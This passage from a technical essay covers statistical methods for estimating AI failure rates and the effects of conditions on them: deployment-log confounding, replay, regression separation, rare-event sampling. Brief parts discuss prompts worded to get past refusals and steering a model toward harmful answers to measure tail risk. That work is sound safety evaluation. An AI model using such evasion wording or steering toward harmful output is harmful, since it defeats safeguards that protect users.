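The averages also combine very different features. Adding one feature to GSM8K questions lowered accuracy by 9 to 46 points, although the largest drop came from only five edited questions. Some edits changed more than one thing. To make a shopping problem involve four kinds of clothing instead of three, the rewriter added three shirts at $15 each, which also made the text longer and added a multiplication.

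An engineer can measure how long a task takes a human but can't assign that time, just as they can't assign the difficulty of an invoice. They therefore can't build a pair of tasks that differ only in human time. An experiment has to vary something more specific, such as the number of files the agent must change.

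## Estimating effects from deployment logs

Once the invoice reader is in service, the company has a log of the invoices it processed, the model's answers and any corrections clerks made later. The second amounts and bad scans in the log are real and appear in the combinations that occur in use, so the engineer doesn't have to ask whether an artificial edit resembles the real condition. The log may also contain conditions that nobody thought to test.

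But nobody assigned those conditions at random, so logs share the weakness of the feature weights in the previous section. People also often choose a condition because of what they see on the invoice, and the company doesn't always find out whether an answer was right.

### A comparison that reverses

Suppose clerks can attach a worked example that shows the model how to read a similar invoice. They attach one to 80% of 1,000 hard invoices and 20% of 1,000 easy ones, and it halves the failure rate in both groups (illustrative figures):

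| Invoices | Wrong with an example | Wrong without one |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Easy | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Both together | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |

The multiplier is 0.5 in each group but 1.46 when the groups are pooled. An engineer who regressed failure on the example alone would conclude that examples cause errors. A longer log would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate.

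Difficulty is a confounder here, because it affects both whether a clerk attaches an example and whether the model fails:

$$\text{worked example} \;\leftarrow\; \text{difficulty} \;\rightarrow\; \text{failure}$$

This is likely to happen whenever people use a safeguard where they expect trouble. The same problem can arise when people choose a model. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) point out in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* that the difficulty of a software project may influence both which coding assistant a developer uses and whether the resulting code works.

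### Adjustment, weighting and their assumptions

If the log records difficulty, the engineer can compare failure rates within each group and then average over all 2,000 invoices. The average is (10% + 1%)/2 = 5.5% with an example and (20% + 2%)/2 = 11% without, which gives the correct multiplier of 0.5.

Weighting each invoice by the inverse of the probability of the treatment it received gives the same result. With an example, a hard invoice counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and an easy one 1/0.2 = 5 times, so the 82 failures become 80 × 1.25 + 2 × 5 = 110 out of 2,000, or 5.5%. Without an example, the two weights swap, and the 56 failures become 40 × 5 + 16 × 1.25 = 220 out of 2,000, or 11%.

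Both methods assume that the log includes every important confounder. They also need overlap, meaning that invoices of each kind sometimes get an example and sometimes don't. If clerks attached an example to every hard invoice, the log would contain no evidence about hard invoices without one.

Adjustment also requires an accurate measure of the confounder. Suppose the log's difficulty label is wrong for one invoice in five, at random. Adjusting for that label gives failure rates of 7.5% with an example and 7.0% without, so including an example appears not to help, even though it halves the failure rate.

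Few published studies seem to estimate the causes of language-model failures from real usage. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) comes close, using regression to predict whether conversations with a model succeeded. More fluent users, meaning those more skilled at working with AI, succeeded more often after adjustment for task complexity and conversation length. The paper rightly calls fluency a predictor, because fluent users may also differ in what they ask for. Longer conversations succeeded less often, possibly because users try again after a failure. Adjusting for something that failure changes, such as length, can distort the other estimates.

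*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) applied weighting to prompt edits made by optimisation software. It describes its findings as adjusted associations, not causal effects, partly because one edit often changed several features of the prompt. Another reason is that the software's earlier steps may have influenced both its later edits and the results.

The engineer can check for leftover confounding with a negative control, which is an outcome that the confounder can affect but the condition can't. Suppose a separate program reads the invoice date before any clerk sees the invoice. A worked example attached after that can't cause errors in the date. If invoices with an example still have more date errors after adjustment, they must be harder in some way that the adjustment missed. Finding no difference in date errors is reassuring only if the features that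 make dates hard to read also make amounts hard to read.

**Sensitivity analysis.** The engineer can also calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result. If a hidden feature is $a$ times as common among invoices with the condition and multiplies the failure rate by $b$, it can inflate the multiplier by a factor of at most

$$\frac{ab}{a+b-1}$$

In the example, hard invoices are four times as common among invoices with a worked example as among those without, and they fail ten times as often as easy ones. The formula gives a limit of 40/13 = 3.1, and the actual distortion was 1.46/0.5 = 2.9. For an adjusted multiplier of 1.8, a hidden feature with $a = b = 3$ would be just enough to explain the whole effect. Someone who knows the invoices has to judge whether such a feature is plausible, because the calculation can't establish whether one exists.

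### Failures that never reach the log

Even a log with no confounding can give the wrong multiplier if clerks notice a larger share of errors under one condition than another. If they notice the same share under every condition, the rates are too low but the multiplier is right, as with a grader that overlooks failures. Suppose the true error rate is 2% on invoices with one amount and 4% on invoices with a second amount. Clerks notice 80% of the errors on invoices with one amount but only 40% on those with two, because last month's balance looks like a plausible answer. The log then shows an error rate of 1.6% for both, and the second amount appears harmless.

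Evidence from real conversations suggests that how often users notice failures varies with the task. *A paradox of AI fluency* found that complex tasks succeeded less often and that their failures were less visible. User ratings are an imperfect substitute for labels. *MonitrLLM* (2026) found a failure in 45 of 194 conversations. Users rated those 45 at 3.02 on average and the rest at 4.54. Counting only the worst ratings would probably have missed many of the 45. One participant wrote that the model hadn't understood what they wanted but that its feedback was still helpful.

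**Abandoned sessions.** Suppose clerks use a chat version of the reader and go back to reading invoices by hand after the first wrong answer. Half of them have hard batches, with 30% of answers wrong, and half have easy batches, with 5% wrong. The failure rate is 17.5% on the first request of a session, 15.6% on the second and 13.8% on the third. The rate falls because clerks with hard batches leave sooner, not because the model improves during a session.

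Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how refusals affect whether users send another message. The study covers 15 deployed models, and 13 sets of conversations gave precise enough estimates. In seven of these, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, the effect was indistinguishable from zero, though one estimate was positive, which Kireyev attributes to users who retried the refused request. Failures can therefore shorten sessions for some groups of users and lengthen them for others, so an analyst can't apply a standard correction.

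Routing can bias estimates from deployment logs, because companies often send difficult requests to a stronger model or a person. Suppose a second amount on an invoice doubles the model's failure rate, from 1% to 2% on easy invoices and from 10% to 20% on hard ones, and the software sends every hard invoice with a second amount to a clerk. The invoices with a second amount that reach the model are then all easy, and it fails on 2% of them. If half of the invoices without a second amount are hard, the model fails on 5.5% of those. The multiplier estimated from the model's log is therefore 0.36, although the true value is 2.

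**Review.** Suppose clerks check every invoice with a second amount, plus any invoice that a supplier complains about. Suppliers complain about half of the wrong payments and 1% of the correct ones. In this example, the second amount has no effect on failure:

| | Invoices | Wrong | Reviewed | Wrong among those reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second amount | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 1,000 | 20 (2%) |
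| No second amount | 9,000 | 180 (2%) | 178 | 90 (51%) |

Among the reviewed invoices, the second amount seems to prevent nearly all failures. The reason is that both the second amount and a wrong answer make review more likely:

$$\text{second amount} \;\rightarrow\; \text{review} \;\leftarrow\; \text{wrong amount}$$

An invoice without a second amount is reviewed only after a complaint, and complaints often follow errors. Statisticians call a variable with two causes, like review, a collider. Looking only at cases with one value of a collider, such as only reviewed invoices, can create a false association, whereas adjusting for a confounder removes one.

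The company can fix this by choosing invoices for review at random, whether or not anyone complained. It can sample groups at different rates as long as it records those rates. For instance, clerks could check 500 random invoices with a second amount and 500 without, expecting about 10 errors in each group. To estimate the overall failure rate, the engineer would weight the two groups by their shares of all invoices. Random sampling solves the problem of missing labels but not confounding, because invoices with a second amount may still have worse scans than those without.

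### Using chance in the live system

A language model may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. Kireyev used this variation as a natural experiment. If two users send nearly identical prompts and the model refuses only one, the refusal was probably due to chance, so any later difference in the users' behaviour is evidence of the refusal's effect. Kireyev compared closely matched prompts and covered the rest of the data with a model that combined adjustment and weighting.

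The prompts in a matched pair can differ. One may contain wording meant to get around the model's restrictions, which could both prevent a refusal and indicate a determined user. Kireyev therefore reports how much such a hidden difference would have to multiply the odds of refusal before it overturned each result. All four estimators in the study assume that no such difference matters, so agreement between them can't confirm that assumption. The method also needs overlap between refused and answered prompts. Kireyev excluded Llama-2-13b-chat from the main results because it refused 68% of the risky prompts, which left too few answered ones for comparison.

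This approach relies on chance in the model's output, so it can estimate a condition's effect on failure when the model itself creates the condition. The coding agent in the first section failed more often after a failed edit. To estimate that effect, an engineer could compare runs of the same task in which the first edit happened to succeed with runs in which it happened to fail. The approach can't estimate the effect of a second amount, because the supplier decides whether to print one.

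The software can randomize conditions that the company controls. On 10% of invoices, it could ignore the clerk's preference and attach a worked example with a 50% chance. With 20,000 invoices a month, this would give about 1,000 invoices with an example and 1,000 without, with about 55 failures in the first group and 110 in the second. The software could also give hard invoices an 80% chance of an example and easy ones 20%, provided that it draws at random and logs the probability, which the engineer then uses for weighting. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes an earlier case in which the search engine Bing randomly varied the positions of its top advertisements to measure the effect of position.

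Randomizing conditions during deployment exposes real users to the worse option. A company may accept that when testing worked examples, but Kireyev notes that an experiment on refusals would require the model to comply with risky requests it would otherwise refuse. Companies that access a model through a provider's interface also can't adjust how readily it refuses.

### Replaying logged inputs

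The engineer can rerun the logged inputs with the condition changed, which avoids experimenting on users. If the engineer runs all 2,000 invoices both with and without a worked example, about 110 should fail with the example and about 220 without it. The two runs of each invoice form a matched pair, so the clerks' reasons for attaching examples no longer affect the comparison.

The engineer needs a rule for choosing worked examples for the 1,000 invoices that had none. The replay then measures the effect of examples chosen by that rule, and these may help less than examples a clerk picked to suit a particular invoice.

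A language model's answer depends on its input, its configuration and chance. A company that stores the full input, including the instructions and any documents the software looked up, can therefore run the same case again for as long as the same version of the model is available. Researchers can't replay an accident with a human crew in this way, because the crew would remember it, a new crew would have different habits, and no recording captures everything the original crew knew or noticed.

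Replay shows what the model would have answered, but someone must still judge the answer. A clerk can determine the correct amount on an invoice, but the success of a summary may depend on what the reader wanted, and the log contains no rating for an answer the reader never saw. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that replay combined with a small randomized experiment is enough to compare models in such cases. The experiment randomly assigns models to users and collects the users' ratings. The analyst uses these ratings to predict how users would rate the replayed outputs, then averages the predictions for each model. The proof requires that the experiment include the same kinds of inputs and outputs as the replay.

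The ordinary log isn't necessary for this comparison, but it can make the estimate more precise. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of estimating the ratings, most of which used the log to some degree, and none worked best in every setting. An estimate from the log alone is still biased by users' choice of model.

Their proof covers only single exchanges. In a longer conversation, the user's second message responds to the first answer. If a clerk wrote "no, the other total" but the replayed model had already given the other total, the logged message doesn't make sense. Replaying an AI agent raises a similar problem when the log describes files as an earlier run left them.

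The engineer can replay one step at a time, keeping the logged history fixed up to that point. This measures the effect on the next step but not how a changed answer would have altered the rest of the session. If the agent worked without people, the engineer can replay the whole task after restoring the files and databases to their original state. If a person took part, the engineer has to simulate that person, and the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

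### A multiplier of 1.5 billion

Nuclear researchers cannot use replay, so they analyse whatever conditions occurred in training. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute built the HuREX framework to extract errors and their circumstances from simulator sessions, and stored the results in the OPERA database. *Estimating HEPs and PSF Effects Using Full-Scope Simulator Data* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2016) used 223 of these records to estimate multipliers by logistic regression. An automatic procedure selected the conditions for each type of error from more than 20 candidates.

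In one task, operators compared plant parameters 395 times and made five errors of commission, meaning they did the task wrongly rather than omitting it. In the regression, the estimated odds of such an error were 1,522,000,000 times as high when the crew faced two or more scenarios at once ("multiple events").

This number rests on very little data. The published intercept corresponds to odds of 0.01028 for comparisons without multiple events, which is 4/389, or four errors and 389 successes. That leaves one error among at most two comparisons with multiple events.

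The cause is separation, which occurs when a condition, or a combination of conditions, perfectly predicts an outcome in the data. Suppose there was one comparison with multiple events and it failed. The model's failure probability for that comparison is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta-4.58)}}$$

where −4.58 is the logarithm of 0.01028 and $\beta$ is the coefficient for multiple events. A $\beta$ of 10 gives 0.996 and a $\beta$ of 20 gives 0.9999998. A larger $\beta$ always fits better, so the best estimate is infinite. The software stops when the improvement becomes too small to matter, here at 21.1, and $e^{21.1}$ is about 1.5 billion. As Hashibe, Hongo and Shinozaki (2026), in *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization*, explain, the reported value depends on the program's stopping rule.

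Kim and colleagues recognised that many of their multipliers were far too high because errors were rare, and discussed only the types with at least eight errors. This excluded the worst results, including a multiplier of about 10²³ that came from a single error. But requiring a minimum number of errors doesn't rule out separation, since all eight could occur under the same condition.

Separation can be harder to spot. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) analyses a survey in which everyone who had paid a lake's annual fee also visited it. Logistic regression gave an odds ratio of 8.7 million with a p-value of 0.98, so an analyst might wrongly drop the fee as unimportant. A regression for risk ratios on the same data gave an ordinary-looking multiplier of 2.1 with a tiny p-value, and the only sign of a problem was the software's warnings. Rusch and colleagues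 recommend checking directly for separation in every analysis of this kind.

A large log doesn't prevent separation, because a rare condition may still have only a few cases. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) found infinite estimates in data with about 5.5 million observations.

**Penalized regression.** Firth's method, a common remedy, adds a penalty that keeps the estimates finite. For a simple table of counts, it is equivalent to adding 0.5 to every cell. If the one comparison with multiple events failed, the odds multiplier becomes

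$$\frac{1.5/0.5}{4.5/389.5} = 260$$

with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 9 to 7,300. That is more honest than 1.5 billion but still too imprecise to use. The interval also ignores that the procedure searched through many conditions and error types, which makes a chance match likely somewhere.

The penalty can also distort failure rates, because it pulls predicted probabilities toward one half. Hashibe and colleagues show this with surgical infections, which affected only three of 195 smokers. The smokers' adjusted risk was 1.7% with ordinary regression and 2.2% with Firth's method, and the risk ratio between smokers and non-smokers rose from 3.6 to 4.2. Two modified versions of the penalty gave ratios of 4.2 and 3.0. Collecting more data until the separation disappears also works, but *Bring More Data!* found this inefficient compared with Firth's correction. Another remedy, covered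 in a later section, is to add prior knowledge, as Kim and Park (2019) did in *Incorporating prior knowledge with simulation data to estimate PSF multipliers*.

**The later analyses.** Kim, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the quantitative relation between PSFs and HEPs from full-scope simulator data*, analysed more than 10,000 data points. These came from the same number of training records, 223, but the researchers merged the error types into broader groups, so each regression had more errors to work with. Kim, Jung and Park (2018), in *Estimating PSF Effects using Logistic Regression (LR) and Bayesian Inference of LR*, compare the results with SPAR-H:

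| Condition | Error | Estimated multiplier | Closest SPAR-H multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing statement in the procedure | Wrong action when gathering information | 12.4 | 5 |
| Contingency step in an emergency | Wrong instruction | 36.7 | 5 |
| Scenario not in the current training | Omitted instruction | 45.4 | 10 or 3 |

These numbers are at least believable, and "multiple events" is no longer among the selected conditions. One coefficient, −16.5, still looks like a result of separation, since it would divide the odds of a diagnosis error by about 14 million.

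Broader groups don't remove confounding. Training applies to a whole scenario, and the records cover only 14 scenarios, so the 10,000 data points contain far less information about training than 10,000 independent ones would. Anything else that made the untrained scenarios harder could account for part of the 45.4. The slides list overlapping conditions and hidden variables among the limitations.

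The 2016 analysis also contains a selection effect. Leaders gave fewer wrong instructions during steps that required continuous monitoring. Kim and colleagues suggest this may be because leaders omitted many of the instructions for those steps, which left fewer chances to give a wrong one.

New data changed the list of significant conditions again. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes a table of 45,000 rows from the simulator of a digital control room. For information gathering, the only significant condition was an urgent additional task, which multiplied the error rate by about 4.5. Confusing statements were no longer significant. The new control room may explain the change, but a procedure that selects conditions can also replace one with another that tends to occur alongside it.

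If the log contains three invoices with a torn page and the model misread all three, the regression will give an infinite multiplier for torn pages. An engineer can test the effect directly by tearing the corner off several hundred printed invoices, scanning them before and after, and running the model on both sets of scans.

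## How many runs rare failures require

Suppose the invoice reader gets 300 different invoices right in a row. Its observed failure rate is zero, but its true failure rate may be higher. We can use these results to set an upper limit on the true rate.

### When nothing fails

If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

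$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, holds because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ for small $p$, and $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. For 300 runs without a failure, the limit is about 1%. For the four simulator crews who all succeeded at a task, the exact formula gives 53%. The Bayesian range quoted earlier for those crews ended at 36% because it included a starting assumption about the probability.

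To claim a failure rate below 0.1%, an engineer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,700 runs if one of them fails. Even a model with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. For an 80% chance, its true rate would have to be about 0.007%.

An engineer whose model fails the test may edit the instructions and try again. A version with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1% passes 5% of the time, so if the engineer tries ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe a related problem with repairs in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A repair can introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to gain confidence in the repair is to run the software for a long time without a failure. The engineer should therefore restart the count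 after each edit and report the failed attempts.

### Detecting a multiplier

The power of a study is its chance of finding a statistically significant effect when the effect is real. For two separate groups, the number of runs per group that gives 80% power at the 5% level is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

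| Base rate | Runs per group to detect a multiplier of 2 | Failures expected in both groups together | Runs per group to detect a multiplier of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,140 | 68 | 3,820 |
| 0.1% | 23,500 | 71 | 78,400 |
| 0.01% | 235,000 | 71 | 785,000 |

The number of runs grows about 200-fold from the top row to the bottom, but a doubling always takes about 70 failures to detect. When failures are rare, a count of $x$ failures has a variance of about $x$, so its logarithm has a variance of about $1/x$. If $x_1$ failures occur with the condition and $x_0$ without it, in groups of equal size, then

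$$\operatorname{Var}(\ln \text{risk ratio}) \approx \frac{1}{x_1}+\frac{1}{x_0}$$

With 40 failures in one group and 20 in the other, the 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from about 1.2 to 3.4, whether each group had 1,000 runs or 200,000. Narrowing it to between 1.6 and 2.5 takes about 231 and 116 failures, which requires 5,800 runs per group at a base rate of 2%, or 116,000 at 0.1%.

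All these figures assume a different invoice for every run. Reruns of the same invoices count for less, by the design effect described earlier.

### Interactions and pairs

The factorial study of second amounts and noisy scans had 5,000 invoices in each of its four cells. With 2,000 per cell, the same failure rates would give 40, 80, 120 and 160 failures. The observed rate for both conditions together is 8%, and multiplication predicts 12%, a ratio of 0.67. All four counts contribute to the uncertainty:

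$$\frac{1}{40}+\frac{1}{80}+\frac{1}{120}+\frac{1}{160}-\frac{4}{2{,}000} = 0.050$$

The last term is a small correction for failures that aren't very rare. The resulting interval for the ratio is 0.43 to 1.03, which still includes 1. For 80% power, the study needs about 4,800 runs per cell, or 19,200 in total, compared with 2,280 to detect the doubling on clean scans. With a base rate of 0.1% and the same multipliers, it would need about 99,000 runs per cell.

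Pairing reduces these numbers. In the earlier matched pairs, 3% of invoices failed only with the second amount and 1% failed only without it. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 780 invoices, each run in both versions, instead of 1,140 in each of two groups. With the same proportions at a base rate of 0.1%, it takes about 15,700 pairs instead of 23,500 invoices per group. Pairing helps most when every invoice that fails without the second amount also fails with it, because then no failures offset one another. Even then, the engineer would need about 7,800 pairs.

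Running all four versions of each invoice also reduces the number of runs needed for interactions. If failures in any two versions have a correlation of about one third, as in the matched pairs, the number falls from 4,800 per cell to about 3,200.

### Intervals for small counts

Many evaluators calculate a 95% interval as $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed failure rate. This formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show how it breaks down in small samples. The table applies it, and three alternatives that they tested, to 300 runs:

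| Method | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve formula | 0% to 0% | −0.32% to 0.99% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.26% | 0.06% to 1.86% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 1.22% | 0.01% to 1.84% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.01% to 1.22% | 0.08% to 1.84% |

The upper limits for zero failures are higher than the 1% from the rule of three because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

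Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with known success rates, drawn evenly from 0 to 1. With 100 questions, the bell-curve formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. They contain it much less often when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 0.2%, 300 runs produce no failures 55% of the time. The formula then gives an interval containing only zero, which excludes the true rate.

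They recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide. Clopper–Pearson still has an advantage for safety claims because its coverage never falls below the stated level. Their advice is for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, but when failures are rare, the engineer should choose a method based on the number of failures. A test of 10,000 invoices with two failures still needs one of these methods.

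When a test's questions come in groups, clustered standard errors can account for the grouping, but in simulations of small tests they also gave intervals that missed the true value too often. An engineer with invoices from only a few suppliers would have this problem.

A multiplier's denominator can also be zero. Suppose the engineer tests two equal groups of invoices, and none fail in the group without the second amount while eight fail in the group with it. If the true multiplier is $R$, each failure falls in the second group with probability $R/(1+R)$. When $R$ is 1.7, the probability that all eight fall there is 2.5%, so the 95% interval for $R$ runs from 1.7 to infinity. The engineer can report that the second amount raises the failure rate but can't put an upper limit on the multiplier.

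### Stopping early and testing many conditions

Runs cost money, so an engineer may want to check the results along the way and stop once they are significant. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. Requiring a p-value below about 1.6% at each check brings the overall chance back to 5%. The maximum number of runs is then about 23% higher for the same power, though many studies will stop sooner.

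When failures are rare, the engineer can instead decide in advance how many failures to collect. For example, the engineer alternates invoices with and without the second amount and stops at the 70th failure. About half the failures should come from invoices with the second amount if it has no effect, and about 47 of the 70 if it doubles the failure rate. The test will detect a doubling about 80% of the time. With this plan, the engineer doesn't have to guess the base rate, which is often what they know least about.

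Testing more conditions makes a false positive more likely. If 20 conditions have no effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each condition's p-value must be no greater than 0.25%. Detecting a doubling from a base rate of 2% then takes about 2,170 runs per group instead of 1,140. An engineer who is only picking conditions for further study can use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the conditions selected. The engineer ranks the 20 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 5% times its rank divided by 20, and keeps every condition up to that rank.

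Neither correction removes the exaggeration that comes from selecting significant results. Suppose a condition's true multiplier is 1.5 and the engineer tests it with 1,000 runs per group at a base rate of 2%. The observed multiplier must reach about 1.75 to be significant, so almost every significant estimate will be too high. The engineer should rerun the selected conditions on new invoices before publishing their multipliers.

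### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling makes failures more frequent in the test, then gives each one a smaller weight. Suppose 0.5% of invoices are both faint and handwritten. The model misreads 10% of these and 0.01% of the rest, for an overall rate of 0.06%. An engineer draws 1,000 invoices from each group and weights the two failure rates by the groups' shares of all invoices, 0.5% and 99.5%. About 100 failures in the first group contribute 0.05 percentage points to the estimate, with little uncertainty.

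The second group contributes the other 0.01 points on average, but about 90% of the time it produces no failures. In most of the remaining cases, a single failure adds 0.1 points. By the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3% in that group, five times the true overall rate. The method works if the engineer knows where the failures are, but the sample can't confirm that.

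Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling on a model's answers to one fixed input. They add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely, and collect answers from this altered model. Each harmful answer then gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one:

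$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if answer $x_i$ is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer with probability 2% and the original gives it with probability 0.001%, each appearance of that answer counts as 1/2,000 of a failure.

Angell and colleagues showed that testing a single answer per request can miss rare failures. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling generally matched the estimates from these large samples with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

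That comparison can't validate the smallest estimates. At a probability of 0.01%, a model gives one harmful answer in 10,000 on average, and the comparison excluded requests for which the large sample contained no harmful answers. One published estimate is 5 in a trillion, which no feasible sample could check. The method also assumes that the altered model produces every important kind of failure often enough to appear in the sample. If it rarely produces one kind, the sample will usually miss it, and the estimate will look precise but be too low.

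This method requires access to the model's weights, and the program that judges the answers can make mistakes. A precise estimate for one input may also be a poor guide to similar inputs. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of failure rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst of 25 rewordings. Choosing the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical change, but Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude.

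An earlier study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), searched over inputs instead of answers. It estimated how often random text would make a very small language model choose a particular next word or word fragment. The true probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion random inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling did better than methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations. However, before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice.

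*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested the same methods without that adjustment. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest outputs, so it returned an estimate of zero. The best extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. It splits each internal state into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,000 states into about 4.3 billion combinations. Recombining them is valid only if the two parts vary independently.

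### Harsher conditions

Engineers often test mechanical parts under extra load and extrapolate to normal use. Suppose heavy speckle on the scans, at levels 5, 4 and 3, gives failure rates of 8%, 2% and 0.5% (invented figures). The rate falls by a factor of four with each step down, so the engineer predicts about 0.03% at level 1, which is normal use.

Suppose another cause, unrelated to speckle, adds 0.1 percentage points at every level. With 5,000 runs at level 3, the engineer would expect 30 failures instead of 25, a difference that chance could easily hide. The true rate at level 1 would be about 0.13%, four times the prediction. Extrapolation assumes that the failures seen under harsh conditions have the same causes as those in normal use, and tests under harsh conditions can't establish this.

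Littlewood and Strigini argue that such an assumption has little support in software, because software failures come from particular combinations of events and not "from excessive levels of some identifiable stress factor". They add that nobody knows how to measure the stress of a software system's environment well enough to relate one environment to another. The objection may be weaker for an image model, whose error rate can rise smoothly with speckle. It still applies to changes in wording, where two versions of a request can have very different failure rates and there is no scale of harshness for comparing them.

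Harsher conditions can also change the multiplier itself, as noisy scans did for the second amount in the factorial example.

### Near misses

A count of failures does not distinguish narrow successes from easy ones. If the engineer can see the model's internal scores, a continuous measure may show how close each run came to failing. One such measure is the difference between the score of the correct amount and that of the highest-scoring alternative.

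Parulekar and Liu use a margin of this kind in a method called multilevel splitting. They break one very small probability into a product of larger ones:

$$P(s\ge L_K) = P(s\ge L_1)\times P(s\ge L_2\mid s\ge L_1)\times\dots\times P(s\ge L_K\mid s\ge L_{K-1})$$

Here $s$ measures closeness to the rare output, and the levels rise from $L_1$ to $L_K$, where the output occurs. The procedure starts with a large set of internal states, discards those below the first level and copies the rest. It then changes the copies slightly at random, keeping a change only if the state stays above the level, and repeats these steps at the next level. If half the states pass each level, 20 levels are enough to estimate a probability of about one in a million.

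On average, this method came closer to the true probabilities than the older ones, though its estimates for individual outputs were more scattered than those of the extrapolation method. Across the methods tested, the typical spread of errors ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, or from a factor of 4 to more than 1,000. When the scoring penalised underestimates much more than overestimates, the older extrapolation method did better because it tended to overestimate.

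Even the reference values were uncertain. An output with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a standard error of about half the estimate.

The changed states follow a statistical model fitted to ordinary states. That model may be wrong for extreme states, some of which may not correspond to any possible input. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe the estimates as diagnostic evidence, not guaranteed limits. They tested only models with one to four layers, so the method's accuracy on current models is unknown.

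Estimates based on margins can also be too low for the invoice reader. If the model confidently mistakes last month's balance for the total, it may go straight from a clear success on one invoice to a clear failure on the next, and ordinary invoices would then show few near misses.

### Extrapolating from the worst inputs

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to predict how likely the worst input in a much larger deployment is to produce an unwanted behaviour. They estimate this probability, $p$, for each test input and convert it to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the share of inputs that score at least as high, and extend the line to rarer inputs.

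For example, suppose the worst 1% of invoices have a failure probability $p$ of at least 0.1%, and the worst 0.1% have a failure probability of at least 1%. Then $-\ln p$ falls by one third, from 6.9 to 4.6, when the share becomes ten times smaller. If it keeps falling by one third of its current value with each further factor of ten, the worst invoice in 10,000 has a failure probability of about 5%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

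Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 inputs to predict the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The predicted probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some predictions must have been very far off. The models date from 2024.

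The method assumes that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution and that the ten worst test inputs show the pattern of the rarer ones. If one invoice in 50,000 has a layout that always makes the model fail, a test of 1,000 will probably include no such invoice, and results on the other invoices won't reveal the problem. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions. Angell and colleagues applied a related method to 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the worst cases well, but their random split probably put rewordings of the same request in both the test set and the deployment set. That makes prediction easier than it would be for new requests.

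A prediction within a factor of ten may be enough to decide whether a failure is likely during deployment. It is too rough to measure the effect of a condition that doubles the failure rate, unless the prediction errors with and without the condition are similar enough to cancel.

### The limits of testing

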